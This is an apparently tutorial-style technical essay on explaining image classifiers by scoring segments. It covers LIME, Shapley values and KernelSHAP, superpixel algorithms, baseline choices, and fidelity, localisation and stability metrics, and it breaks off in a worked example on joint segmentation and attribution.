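# Joint segmentation and attribution for model-agnostic explanations of image classifiers

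## Explaining an image classifier by scoring segments

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list. The numbers usually behave as probabilities. For one photograph, the output might be 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar", 0.21 for "Labrador" and small amounts for everything else. This output doesn't show which part of the picture produced the 0.32. Attribution methods estimate this by giving each part of the image a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output for one class. Many of them cut the image into segments (groups of pixels that the method hides, shows and scores as one unit), hide some of them, run the classifier again and record how much the output changes.

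Most of these methods fix the segments first and then score them. Joint segmentation and attribution is an attempt to find the segments and their scores together, so that a badly placed boundary can still be moved based on the classifier's output.

Segment scores can expose a classifier that gets the right answers for a bad reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. Of 27 people who looked at ten of its predictions, 10 trusted it and 12 named snow as a possible cue. After they also saw explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 named snow.

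### Outputs only, and why not pixels

A model-agnostic method uses only the classifier's outputs on inputs that the method chooses. Wei, Chang and colleagues, in *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, call this black-box access. They contrast it with white-box access, where the method also knows the network's structure and parameters and can compute gradients (how the output changes under a tiny change in each pixel). Black-box access provides less information, but it is possible even when the classifier runs on somebody else's server, and it is useful for classifiers such as random forests, whose gradient is zero everywhere. Each piece of information requires a forward pass, which is one run of the classifier on one input.

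The number of forward passes required makes single pixels impractical as units. A common input size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. A linear model with one coefficient per pixel would need more than 50,000 forward passes just to have as many equations as unknowns. Each pass would also provide very little information, since changing one pixel hardly changes the output. Wei and colleagues blame this for the noisy maps they got from a pixel-by-pixel method, which took about 30 minutes per image on their graphics card, compared with about 3 minutes for their own method with 200 segments. A list of 50,176 scores would also be too long for a person to read.

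The usual unit is the superpixel, a small segment of neighbouring pixels with similar colour or texture. The simplest method is to hide superpixels one at a time and record how much the output drops, which is roughly what Wei and colleagues do. This fails when the evidence is redundant. If either of two segments is enough to keep the output high, hiding one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. Ribeiro and colleagues found a related problem with text classifiers. Removing one word at a time did badly at recovering the features a decision tree used, because a single removal often did not change the prediction. Their alternative hides many segments at once, in random combinations, and then works out each segment's contribution.

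### LIME, step by step

The method is called LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The version in the 2016 paper differs in its details from the one in the software package that most people run. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes exactly what the package does by default.

LIME first divides the image $x$ into $d$ segments, with every pixel in exactly one of them. The paper allows any standard superpixel algorithm, and the package uses Quickshift, which gave about 60 segments per image in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments.

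Next, LIME draws random on/off vectors $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$, where $z_j = 1$ means that segment $j$ stays visible and $z_j = 0$ means that it is hidden. The package sets each $z_j$ to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The 2016 version first picks at random how many segments to keep, and then which ones, so its samples include some nearly intact images and some nearly empty ones.

Each vector produces a masked copy of the image, called a perturbation and written $x_z$. Pixels in visible segments keep their values, and pixels in hidden segments take a replacement value, the baseline. The baseline is grey in the 2016 paper, while the package uses each hidden segment's mean colour.

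LIME then runs the classifier on every masked copy and stores $f(x_z)$, the output for the class being explained. This step takes most of the time. The package makes 1,000 forward passes by default, and in 2016 one explanation of Google's Inception network took around ten minutes.

Each sample also gets a weight based on how close it is to the original. The package measures closeness by the cosine distance between $z$ and the vector of all ones, and a kernel of width 0.25 turns this distance into a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on how many segments are hidden, not on which ones. It is 0.98 when a tenth of the segments are hidden, 0.50 when half are hidden, and 0.02 when nine tenths are hidden.

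The last computation fits a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the classifier in the neighbourhood of this one image. LIME's surrogate is linear, and its coefficients minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(z_i)\Bigl(f(x_{z_i}) - w_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $z_i$ is the $i$-th on/off vector, $z_{ij}$ is its entry for segment $j$, $\pi(z_i)$ is the closeness weight, and $f(x_{z_i})$ is the classifier's output on the matching masked copy. The intercept $w_0$ is the surrogate's output with every segment hidden, and $w_j$ is how much showing segment $j$ adds to that output. The penalty $\Omega(w)$ keeps the surrogate simple. The 2016 paper allows at most $K$ non-zero coefficients. It chooses the $K$ segments with the lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.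 The package uses ridge regression, where $\Omega(w)$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. With 1,000 samples, that penalty has little effect.

The coefficients $w_1, \dots, w_d$ are the scores. A positive $w_j$ means that segment $j$ raises the output for the class, and users normally look at the few largest. The probabilities for guitar and Labrador above come from Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. With $K = 10$, the segments that supported the incorrect label "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the error understandable.

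Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge as the number of samples grows. When the kernel is very wide, the limit for segment $j$ is the average output with that segment visible minus the average output with it hidden, with the other segments on or off at random. Their bound on the rate of convergence gives no usable sample size, because at the default width it contains a factor of $e^{64}$. The "local" in the method's name is questionable. With 60 segments, each hidden with probability 1/2, nearly every sample has between 22 and 38 segments hidden, and the weights across that range only fall from about 0.7 to 0.3. The package's surrogate therefore mostly describes how the classifier behaves on images with about half their content hidden.

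Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits of their method. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image, there may be no linear surrogate that matches it well. How well the surrogate matches is one kind of fidelity and can be estimated from the samples. The segments also limit what an explanation can show. For example, switching superpixels on and off cannot reveal that a classifier labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned.

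### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

LIME's kernel, its width and its penalty are all judgement calls. The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players, and it leaves fewer such choices open. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought it together with LIME in a framework they named SHAP. The players are the segments. Write $v(S)$ for the classifier's output when only the segments in the set $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of segment $i$ is

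$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $d$ segments and $|S|$ is the number of segments in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when segment $i$ joins those already visible. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the segments of $S$ come before $i$. So $\phi_i$ is the average change that segment $i$ makes when the segments appear one after another in random order.

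Take an invented picture of a dog with three segments, head, body and grass, and suppose the classifier's output for "dog" is as follows.

| Visible segments | Output for "dog" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| head | 0.40 |
| body | 0.20 |
| grass | 0.10 |
| head, body | 0.70 |
| head, grass | 0.40 |
| body, grass | 0.20 |
| head, body, grass | 0.94 |

The head adds 0.30 when it comes first, 0.50 when it follows only the body, 0.30 when it follows only the grass and 0.74 when it comes last. The formula weights these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives 0.48. The same calculation gives 0.28 for the body. The grass adds 0.24 when the head and body are both present and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.08. The three values total 0.84, the difference between the full image (0.94) and the empty one (0.10).

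Lundberg and Lee use the term local accuracy for the requirement that the scores and the starting value add up to the classifier's output on the actual image. They also require two other properties. Missingness means that any feature absent from the original input scores zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a segment's contribution grows or stays the same in every context, the segment's score must not fall. For scores that add up in this way, the Shapley value is the only rule with all three properties. LIME does not generally have them. When its kernel is very wide, LIME's regression becomes an unweighted linear fit. Fitted to the eight outputs in the table, it gives the segments scores of 0.46, 0.26 and 0.06, with an intercept of −0.01. It therefore predicts 0.77 for the original image, while the classifier outputs 0.94.

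The formula is expensive, because it needs the output for every subset of segments. Three segments have eight subsets, but fifty have about $10^{15}$. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic estimator, gets round this with a result that is not obvious from the formula: LIME's own regression returns exact Shapley values if one drops the penalty and gives a vector with $|z|$ visible segments the weight

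$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}.$$

The denominator is zero for the empty image and the full image, so their weights are infinite. The fit must therefore match those two outputs exactly, which the software enforces as a constraint. In the dog example, the other six vectors all have weight 1/3, and the constrained fit again gives 0.48, 0.28 and 0.08. With more segments, KernelSHAP runs the classifier on a sample of the subsets and solves the same weighted regression, so its scores are estimates. Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer forward passes than sampling each segment's Shapley value separately.

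LIME gives more weight to copies with most of the image intact, whereas the Shapley kernel is symmetric and gives the most weight to individual copies with almost everything visible or almost everything hidden. With fifty segments, a copy that shows one segment has weight 0.02, while a copy that shows twenty-five has a weight below $10^{-15}$. The Owen value, a related quantity, applies to segments already in nested groups and averages over fewer orderings.

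### Where the segments come from

The description so far takes the segments as given. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* that the segmentation determines what each entry of $z$ refers to and how many scores there are, so a different segmentation gives a different regression problem. Implementations still tend to treat the segmentation as a setting. The Python tool visualime has one option for choosing among four segmentation algorithms, and the documentation of LIME's R version, on the R Project site, lists a default of 50 superpixels.

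SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from a regular grid of centres and repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, measuring distance in both colour and position. In *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) gave it two controls, the number of segments and their compactness. High compactness produces tidy, compact segments, while lowering it lets their borders follow edges in the image more closely.

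Quickshift, from *Quick Shift and Kernel Methods for Mode Seeking* (Vedaldi and Soatto, 2008), also treats pixels as points in a space of colour and position. It links each point to its nearest neighbour in a denser part of that space, then cuts every link longer than a threshold. Each group of pixels that are still connected is a segment. The user sets the threshold but cannot directly set the number of segments.

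*Efficient Graph-Based Image Segmentation*, by Felzenszwalb and Huttenlocher, describes the algorithm that software usually lists as "Felzenszwalb". It starts with each pixel as its own region and merges neighbouring regions unless the difference across their border is large compared with the differences inside them. A flat wall and a patch of rough gravel can therefore each end up as one region.

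The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a large neural network that returns a mask for whatever lies at a point or in a box that the user marks. To segment a whole image in *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) prompted SAM with a 32 by 32 grid of points and kept about 100 masks per image after filtering out duplicates. One point on a shirt can produce a mask for the shirt and another for the person wearing it. These masks overlap, but LIME needs each pixel in exactly one segment, so the overlaps must be resolved first. A later version, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a mask for every matching object in the image.

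SAM's regions look much more like objects than the superpixels do, but none of the four algorithms uses the classifier being explained. Achanta and colleagues judged superpixels by how well their borders matched edges that people had drawn on 300 photographs, which is a reasonable test of segmentation but doesn't involve a classifier. With the same settings, each algorithm divides the dog-and-guitar photograph into the same segments whether the label being explained is "electric guitar" or "Labrador", and whether the classifier is a good one or the wolf-in-snow one. Scoring the segments afterwards can't correct a boundary that cuts across the thing the classifier responds to.

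### What replaces a hidden segment

A classifier needs a full grid of pixel values, so "hiding" a segment always means painting something else over it. Black, grey, the segment's mean colour and a blurred copy of the image are all common baselines. The choice enters every score directly. Garreau and Mardaoui worked this out for the case where the classifier is itself linear, with a coefficient $\lambda_u$ for each pixel $u$. LIME's limiting score for segment $j$ is then

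$$w_j = \sum_{u \in \text{segment } j} \lambda_u\,(x_u - b_u),$$

where $x_u$ is the pixel's value and $b_u$ its baseline value. A segment that already matches the baseline scores zero, however large its coefficients are. They showed this on a handwritten digit with a black baseline, where a segment of black background scored zero although the model's coefficients were high there.

Superpixel algorithms are designed to find patches of even colour, and the default of filling a segment with its mean colour barely alters such patches. A clear blue sky will therefore score close to zero even if the classifier relies on its colour. A black baseline would capture that reliance, but it also adds a black shape with hard edges, which the classifier may respond to as well.

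Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the visible features, averaged over the values the hidden ones might have taken. A single fixed replacement gives the same result if the features are independent and the model is linear, but neighbouring patches of a photograph are not independent and a deep network is not linear. Wei and colleagues average in a more limited way. They recolour each segment ten times with colours drawn from the image's own colour distribution and take the mean output, which takes 2,000 forward passes for 200 segments. When they drew the colours at random instead, the map for a photograph of a vulture highlighted most of the surrounding sky. The segmentation and the classifier were the same both times, so two explanation methods must be compared with the same baseline before any difference can be attributed to the segments.

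## How segment explanations are evaluated

Researchers use at least four criteria to judge which of two explanations is better. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the classifier's behaviour. Localisation is how well the high-scoring region matches an object or defect that a person has outlined. Stability is how little the explanation changes when the method runs again. Human preference is which explanation people like or can use. A method can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, warn that an explanation can look reasonable to a person and still misrepresent what the model uses.

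Fidelity alone has many competing definitions. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that any two of three published measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders for the same model and input. Calling one explanation "more faithful" therefore means little without naming the measure.

### Surrogate R²

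*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) separates two families of fidelity measure. One is the error an explanation makes when it predicts the model's output, and the other is the model's response when features disappear. Surrogate R² belongs to the first family. With $g(z_i)$ for the surrogate's prediction on masked copy $i$ and $\bar f$ for the weighted mean of the classifier's outputs,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(x_{z_i}) - g(z_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \pi(z_i)\,\bigl(f(x_{z_i}) - \bar f\bigr)^2}.$$

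An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than predicting the mean each time. The unweighted linear fit to the eight dog outputs has an R² of 0.89, even though its prediction for the original photograph was 0.17 too low. R² can be high despite such an error because it averages over all the masked copies, and the image that the user wanted explained is only one of them.

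R² also depends on the segments, since they determine which masked copies exist. If one segment covers the whole image, there are only two copies, full and empty. A straight line passes through any two points, so R² is exactly 1, even though the explanation doesn't locate the evidence. With many segments, a regression can have as many coefficients as samples and again fit them all exactly. Testing on fresh masks would reveal this overfitting, but not the single-segment problem. An R² of 0.6 on one segmentation and 0.4 on another come from different regression problems, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is closer to the classifier.

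### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two most common measures of the second family, deletion and insertion. For deletion, one removes the highest-scoring pixels first, runs the classifier after each step and plots its output against the fraction of the image removed. A good explanation makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For insertion, one starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and a larger area is better.

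Suppose that in the dog picture the head fills 10% of the image, the body 30% and the grass 60%. Their Shapley values (0.48, 0.28 and 0.08) rank them in that order, and the points on the curve can be read from the earlier table of outputs.

| Removed so far | Fraction removed | Output for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.0 | 0.94 |
| head | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| head, body | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| head, body, grass | 1.0 | 0.10 |

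Joining the points with straight lines gives three trapezoids:

$$0.1\cdot\tfrac{0.94+0.20}{2} + 0.3\cdot\tfrac{0.20+0.10}{2} + 0.6\cdot\tfrac{0.10+0.10}{2} = 0.057 + 0.045 + 0.060 \approx 0.16.$$

Deleting the segments in the opposite order, grass first, gives 0.68. Insertion in the correct order also gives 0.68, because with the same baseline it passes through the same four images as the reversed deletion. Both curves depend only on the order of the scores, so an explanation with scores of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.01 would get the same areas.

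The two measures often disagree, partly because evidence can be redundant. For example, an image might have two segments of equal size, with a classifier output of 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting the first segment doesn't change the output, so the deletion area is 0.7 whichever segment is deleted first. Inserting the first segment raises the output to 0.9. No explanation can score better on deletion for this image, so areas are only comparable for the same image and classifier.

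Sharpness is another reason. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion improves as a map gets sharper, while insertion improves as it spreads out, and that changing the grid size shifts both. Segment size can therefore improve one score while worsening the other. Deletion can also disagree with R². Of Telnoff and colleagues' nine segmentations of document images, the one with the highest R² had the worst deletion area.

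Controls make these scores easier to interpret. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) included a map that scores the centre of every image highest, without using the classifier. On 1,000 ordinary photographs and a standard network, ResNet-50, this map had an insertion area of 0.58. A random map scored 0.35, and two of the 13 real methods scored below 0.58. On deletion, the centre map did worse than the random one. A fairly good insertion area may therefore be partly due to photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle.

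*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. This makes methods easy to rank but hides which of the two areas caused a difference. A method can also optimise the curve directly, as *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) does. That paper notes that a high insertion area shows only that the retained pixels are sufficient along that particular path. If a method has searched for regions that maximise insertion, its insertion score is weak evidence of anything more general.

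### Ties, large segments and tiny evidence

Petsiuk and colleagues designed the curves for maps that score individual pixels. In a segment explanation, all pixels in a segment have the same score. The standard implementation removes 1% of the pixels at each step, or 502 pixels from a 224 by 224 image, so removing the grass in the dog picture would take 60 steps. Software has to order the grass pixels by some other rule, perhaps row by row, and part of the area under the curve then depends on that rule, because it is computed from images with the grass partly removed.

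Removing a whole segment at each step avoids this, but larger segments remove more of the image, so the horizontal axis should measure the share of pixels deleted. If it counts segments instead, the dog curve's three steps have equal width and its area rises from 0.16 to 0.27. Suppose a bad boundary joins the head to the grass, making one segment that covers 70% of the image. This segment still ranks first, and deleting it leaves the body, with an output of 0.20. The bad boundary raises the area from 0.16 to 0.44 when the axis measures pixels, but only from 0.27 to 0.36 when it counts segments, so counting segments removes most of the penalty for deleting 70% of the image in one step.

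Segment size also affects the ranking. If a patch of sky fills half the image and scores 0.10, it outranks a beak that fills 1% and scores 0.08, even though the beak has a far higher score per pixel. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) suggests normalising by area when regions differ widely in size, and reporting results for both coarse and fine partitions. Ranking by total score or by score per pixel is defensible, but a comparison has to apply the same rule to every method.

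On very large images, the steps can be too big. An image 8,192 pixels wide and high has about 67 million pixels, so a 1% step removes about 670,000, while a target of 16 by 16 pixels has only 256. If one explanation ranks the target first and another ranks it behind half a million other pixels, both lose it at the first step, and the curve can't distinguish them. Danese and colleagues therefore space the steps logarithmically, from $2^{-18}$ of the image up to all of it, so the first step on an image of this size is exactly 256 pixels. However, half of the logarithmic axis covers less than 0.2% of the image, so the resulting area mostly reflects the very top of the ranking and is much less sensitive to evidence spread over a wide region. It also isn't comparable with an ordinary deletion area.

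### μFidelity

Deletion and insertion each follow one path through the possible masks. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed sampling many masks instead. One draws random sets $S$ of a fixed size $k$, removes each set from the image, and correlates the drop in output with the total score of what was in the set:

$$\mu\text{Fidelity} = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S| = k}\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr).$$

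Here $\phi_i$ is the attribution of unit $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the units in $S$ set to the baseline. In the dog picture with $k = 1$, removing the head lowers the output by 0.74, removing the body by 0.54, and removing the grass by 0.24. These drops have a correlation of 0.99 with the Shapley values.

Unlike the deletion area, an ordinary correlation uses the gaps between scores, but it ignores their overall scale. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. Adding the same constant to each score also has no effect, because every sampled set has the same size. Some implementations, including the one that Danese and colleagues use, correlate ranks, which discards more of the scale. Infidelity, one of the three measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare, uses the squared difference between predicted and actual change, so it penalises scores on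 the wrong scale. Checking that the scores add up to the output is less informative for Shapley methods because they pass trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes of all methods with that property.

Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. The choices of $k$ and baseline also affect the result. For comparisons between segmentations, the sampled units should be patches that don't depend on any method's segments. Otherwise this measure has the same problem as R².

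### Images unlike the training data

All the measures so far run the classifier on masked images, and the classifier probably never trained on photographs with grey holes. A drop in the output may therefore be caused by the missing evidence or by the hole itself. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region restored to a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon", so they use a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

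The choice of baseline can change which attribution method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that their ranking on the deletion metric changed with the baseline. They proved that the optimal method depends on the baseline even for a linear model. Setting pixel $i$ to zero changes a linear output by the pixel's coefficient times its value, $w_i x_i$, so the best deletion order uses that product. Adding random noise to the pixel changes the output by an amount that depends on $w_i$ but not $x_i$, so the best order uses only the coefficients.

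Insertion rankings looked more stable, but that was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal distribution, compared with about 20% of the deletion score.

A baseline can also make every method look alike. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven attribution methods on a breast MRI classifier. When they replaced patches with black, the best method had a deletion area of 0.346, and a random map had 0.355. When they instead blocked the patches inside the network's attention computation, the best method had 0.336 and the random map 0.512. The classifier was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other models, but black patches removed most of the gap between the best method and the random map.

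One reply to the objection is to choose a better replacement. ROAD, a variant of deletion, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds noise. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) discusses copying pixels from a paired source image, which keeps the result realistic but requires such a pair. Picard and colleagues found that no baseline they tested both removed the information and kept the image close to the training data. They propose an image optimised to produce zero activity in the network's second-last layer, which improves the trade-off but needs access to that layer. Attention masking also needs access to the network's internals. An evaluator who owns the model may have this access even if the explanation method doesn't use it.

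Another reply is ROAR (remove and retrain), in which researchers remove the high-scoring pixels from the training images and train the model again, so that masked images now resemble its training data. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues object in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) that this changes the model being explained. The new network may have learned to use whatever remains. This objection seems decisive if the goal is to explain one particular classifier, though retraining can still show how much useful information the removed regions contained.

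Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the attribution map to the image, rather than removing parts of it, and measure the fall in accuracy. The plain gradient performed best, as they had expected. But a small step along the gradient is, by construction, close to the most effective small change available, so the test favours gradients. For a segment explanation, the test would amount to slightly brightening whole segments, which doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

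The remaining reply is to report several measures with several baselines. The objection still applies, but a result that holds when the baseline changes is less likely to come from one particular way of filling the masked regions. Using several baselines is particularly useful for segment methods, because they compute their scores from masked images. A deletion test with the same baseline can confirm that the scores describe the classifier's behaviour on such images, but not that they describe its behaviour on intact ones.

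### Agreement between runs

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on one image can produce different scores. Telnoff and colleagues measure consistency by running the method $R$ times with fixed segments and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs:

$$C = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho_s\bigl(w^{(a)}, w^{(b)}\bigr),$$

where $w^{(a)}$ is the list of segment scores from run $a$ and $\rho_s$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks. They found that consistency falls as the number of segments grows. Part of what it measures is therefore the number of segments, and one can raise it by making the segmentation coarser. It also counts changes of order among dozens of segments with scores near zero, even if the top three never change. And the formula needs the same segments in every run. For a method that redraws them, one would have to compare pixel maps instead.

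High consistency does not make an explanation correct, as the perfectly consistent centre map described above shows. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several network architectures, ten times each, to predict how authentic an image looks to people. Explanations, including LIME's, were typically stable across the ten copies of one architecture but agreed only weakly between architectures that predicted about equally well. This doesn't prove any of the maps wrong, because the networks may rely on different cues. But it does make a stable map from one network poor evidence about what the task, or a person doing it, depends on.

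### Overlap with the object

Many image collections include outlines of the objects, which allow a quick test of localisation. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by the explanation and the outline by the total area covered by at least one of them. An explanation needs a cut-off before it has an area, so in *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) compute IoU for the top-scoring fraction $q$ of pixels, for every $q$ from 0 to 1. They report the highest IoU (max-IoU) and the area under the curve of IoU against $q$ (AU-IoU).

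The max-IoU cut-off is chosen using the object's outline, which a user explaining a new image wouldn't have. AU-IoU depends on the size of the object. If the object fills a fraction $g$ of the image, a perfect explanation that selects a fraction $q$ of the image has an IoU of $q/g$ up to $q = g$ and $g/q$ after that. Its AU-IoU is therefore $g/2 - g\ln g$, which is 0.57 for an object that fills 40% of the image and 0.28 for one that fills 10%.

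The pointing game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. All pixels in a segment share the same score, so the result for a segment explanation depends on how ties are handled. If any tied pixel on the object counts as a hit, a uniform map scores 1.000. Danese and colleagues instead choose at random among the tied pixels, so a segment explanation's expected score is the share of its top segment that lies on the object. The energy-based version measures the share of the total positive score that falls inside the object's bounding box, so it depends on where a method sets zero as well as on its ranking.

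These scores don't measure fidelity, because a classifier may rely on the background. Petsiuk and colleagues mention a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. An explanation that correctly highlights the road gets a lower score for doing so. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, an explanation that outlined the wolf would get an excellent IoU but be wrong about what the classifier used.

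In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) measured how far an explanation's overlap with a region can diverge from that region's effect on the prediction. They studied two networks that use ultrasound video to estimate how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out. The explanations overlapped the ventricle 3.55 times as much as chance for the first network and 4.20 times as much for the second, a difference of 18%. Han and Kim then replaced either the ventricle or an equal area outside it with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. Replacing the ventricle changed the prediction 2 times as much as replacing the other area for the first network, and 6 times as much for the second. In 62% of cases, the first network's prediction did not change when they replaced the ventricle, or when they replaced the region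 that the explanation picked.

They estimated the chance level by scoring random maps in the same way, since the ventricle's share of the image was not a reliable substitute. The replacement test was misleading when they altered only the two video frames with a doctor's outline. The ventricle appeared not to matter at all because the other 30 frames still showed it.

### Tests with known evidence

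Ideally, evaluators would know in advance what the classifier uses. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) distinguishes checks against human annotations from checks against a model whose reasoning is known. For images, researchers usually approximate the second kind of check by constructing the evidence themselves. Danese and colleagues trained networks to detect a checkerboard square among other patterns. They kept a scene only if the network classified it correctly, by a clear margin, both with and without the square, so the square is known to affect the output.

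Yang and colleagues instead plant a backdoor by training the classifier to associate a small pattern with a chosen class. They use the explanation to rank the pixels of an image containing the pattern, then restore those pixels from the clean original and check whether the prediction recovers. The replacement pixels come from a real image, which reduces the problem of strange inputs.

Such tests come closest to checking an explanation against the truth, but only for the kind of evidence that was planted. A single compact square suits methods that search for one small region and is a poor test of how methods handle evidence that is redundant or spread out. Knowing where the evidence is also doesn't determine how much credit each part should get. A network with a planted backdoor also differs from an ordinary network. Yang and colleagues rated nine benchmarks on four criteria, including whether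 each leaves the model and its inputs unchanged. No benchmark fully met all four, although they rated their own highest.

### Asking people

User studies measure different things depending on the task. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 people which explanations they preferred. This tests plausibility, and people who see a dog may well prefer a tidy dog-shaped region whether or not the classifier used it. Segments that follow visible edges therefore have an advantage in this kind of test. The wolf-and-snow study set a more useful task because it had a right answer, but people who spot one obvious flaw could still miss a subtle one.

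### Counting forward passes

A method can usually improve its estimates by running the classifier more often, so fair comparisons give every method the same number of forward passes. This budget can also affect the segmentation. Rashid and colleagues compared methods at budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 passes and set LIME's number of segments to a fifth of the budget, so LIME had 20 segments at the lowest budget and 200 at the highest.

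Passes are a better unit than seconds when people use different hardware, but they don't always take the same amount of time. On one gigapixel slide in the tests by Danese and colleagues, the method h-Shap took 27,968 passes and 255 seconds, while HSIC took 4,096 passes and 766 seconds. Their software reuses stored results for image tiles that a mask leaves unchanged, so some masks are much faster to evaluate than others. The count also excludes work outside the classifier, such as running a large segmentation network like SAM before the first pass.

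## What is lost when segments are fixed before scoring

With fixed segments, an explanation has one number per segment, and extra forward passes can make those numbers more precise but can't move the segment boundaries. Measuring the resulting loss requires comparing how well the fixed partition and a different partition, with no more segments, match the same classifier outputs.

### Two optimisation problems

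Let each mask $m$ show or hide every pixel separately. Write $P$ for a partition of the image into segments $S_1, \dots, S_K$, and give every pixel in $S_k$ the same score $w_k$. The surrogate's error over $N$ masks is

$$E(P, w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi(m_i)\Bigl(f(x_{m_i}) - w_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_{p \in S_k} m_{ip}\Bigr)^2,$$

where $m_{ip}$ is 1 if mask $i$ shows pixel $p$ and 0 if it hides it. The other symbols mean what they meant for LIME, except that $w_k$ is now a score per pixel. A segment's total score is $w_k$ times its number of pixels.

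A method with a fixed partition $P_0$ solves the problem on the left, and a joint method solves the one on the right:

$$\min_{w} E(P_0, w) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{P:\,|P| \le K}\;\min_{w} E(P, w).$$

If $P_0$ has at most $K$ segments, it is a candidate in the joint problem, so the joint minimum error is no higher than the minimum with $P_0$ fixed. The cap $K$ is necessary because dividing a segment never raises the error, so without a cap, one segment per pixel would always be optimal.

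This guarantee covers only the masks used for the fit, not fresh ones. It also assumes that the method finds the true minimum, but checking every partition is impractical because there are $2^{50175} - 1$ ways to divide 50,176 pixels into just two segments. A search that starts from $P_0$ and accepts only changes that lower the error still keeps the guarantee, though it may stop far from the best partition.

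Both problems must also use the same masked images, which rules out LIME's default baseline of filling each hidden segment with its mean colour. Moving a boundary changes the mean colour of the segments on either side, and so changes what the classifier receives. A search using that baseline would also tend to choose segments of nearly even colour, because hiding them barely changes the output and almost any surrogate then has a small error. A grey or blurred baseline avoids this because it doesn't depend on the partition.

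### Four pixels in a row

Suppose a classifier's output is the sum of the contributions of four pixels, which are 4, 0, 1 and 1, and each mask shows each pixel with probability 1/2. A pixel with contribution $c$ adds $c^2/4$ to the variance of the output, so the total variance is $(16 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 4.5$. If the surrogate gives that pixel a score of $w$, it leaves an error of $(c - w)^2/4$. The best score for a segment is therefore the average contribution of its pixels.

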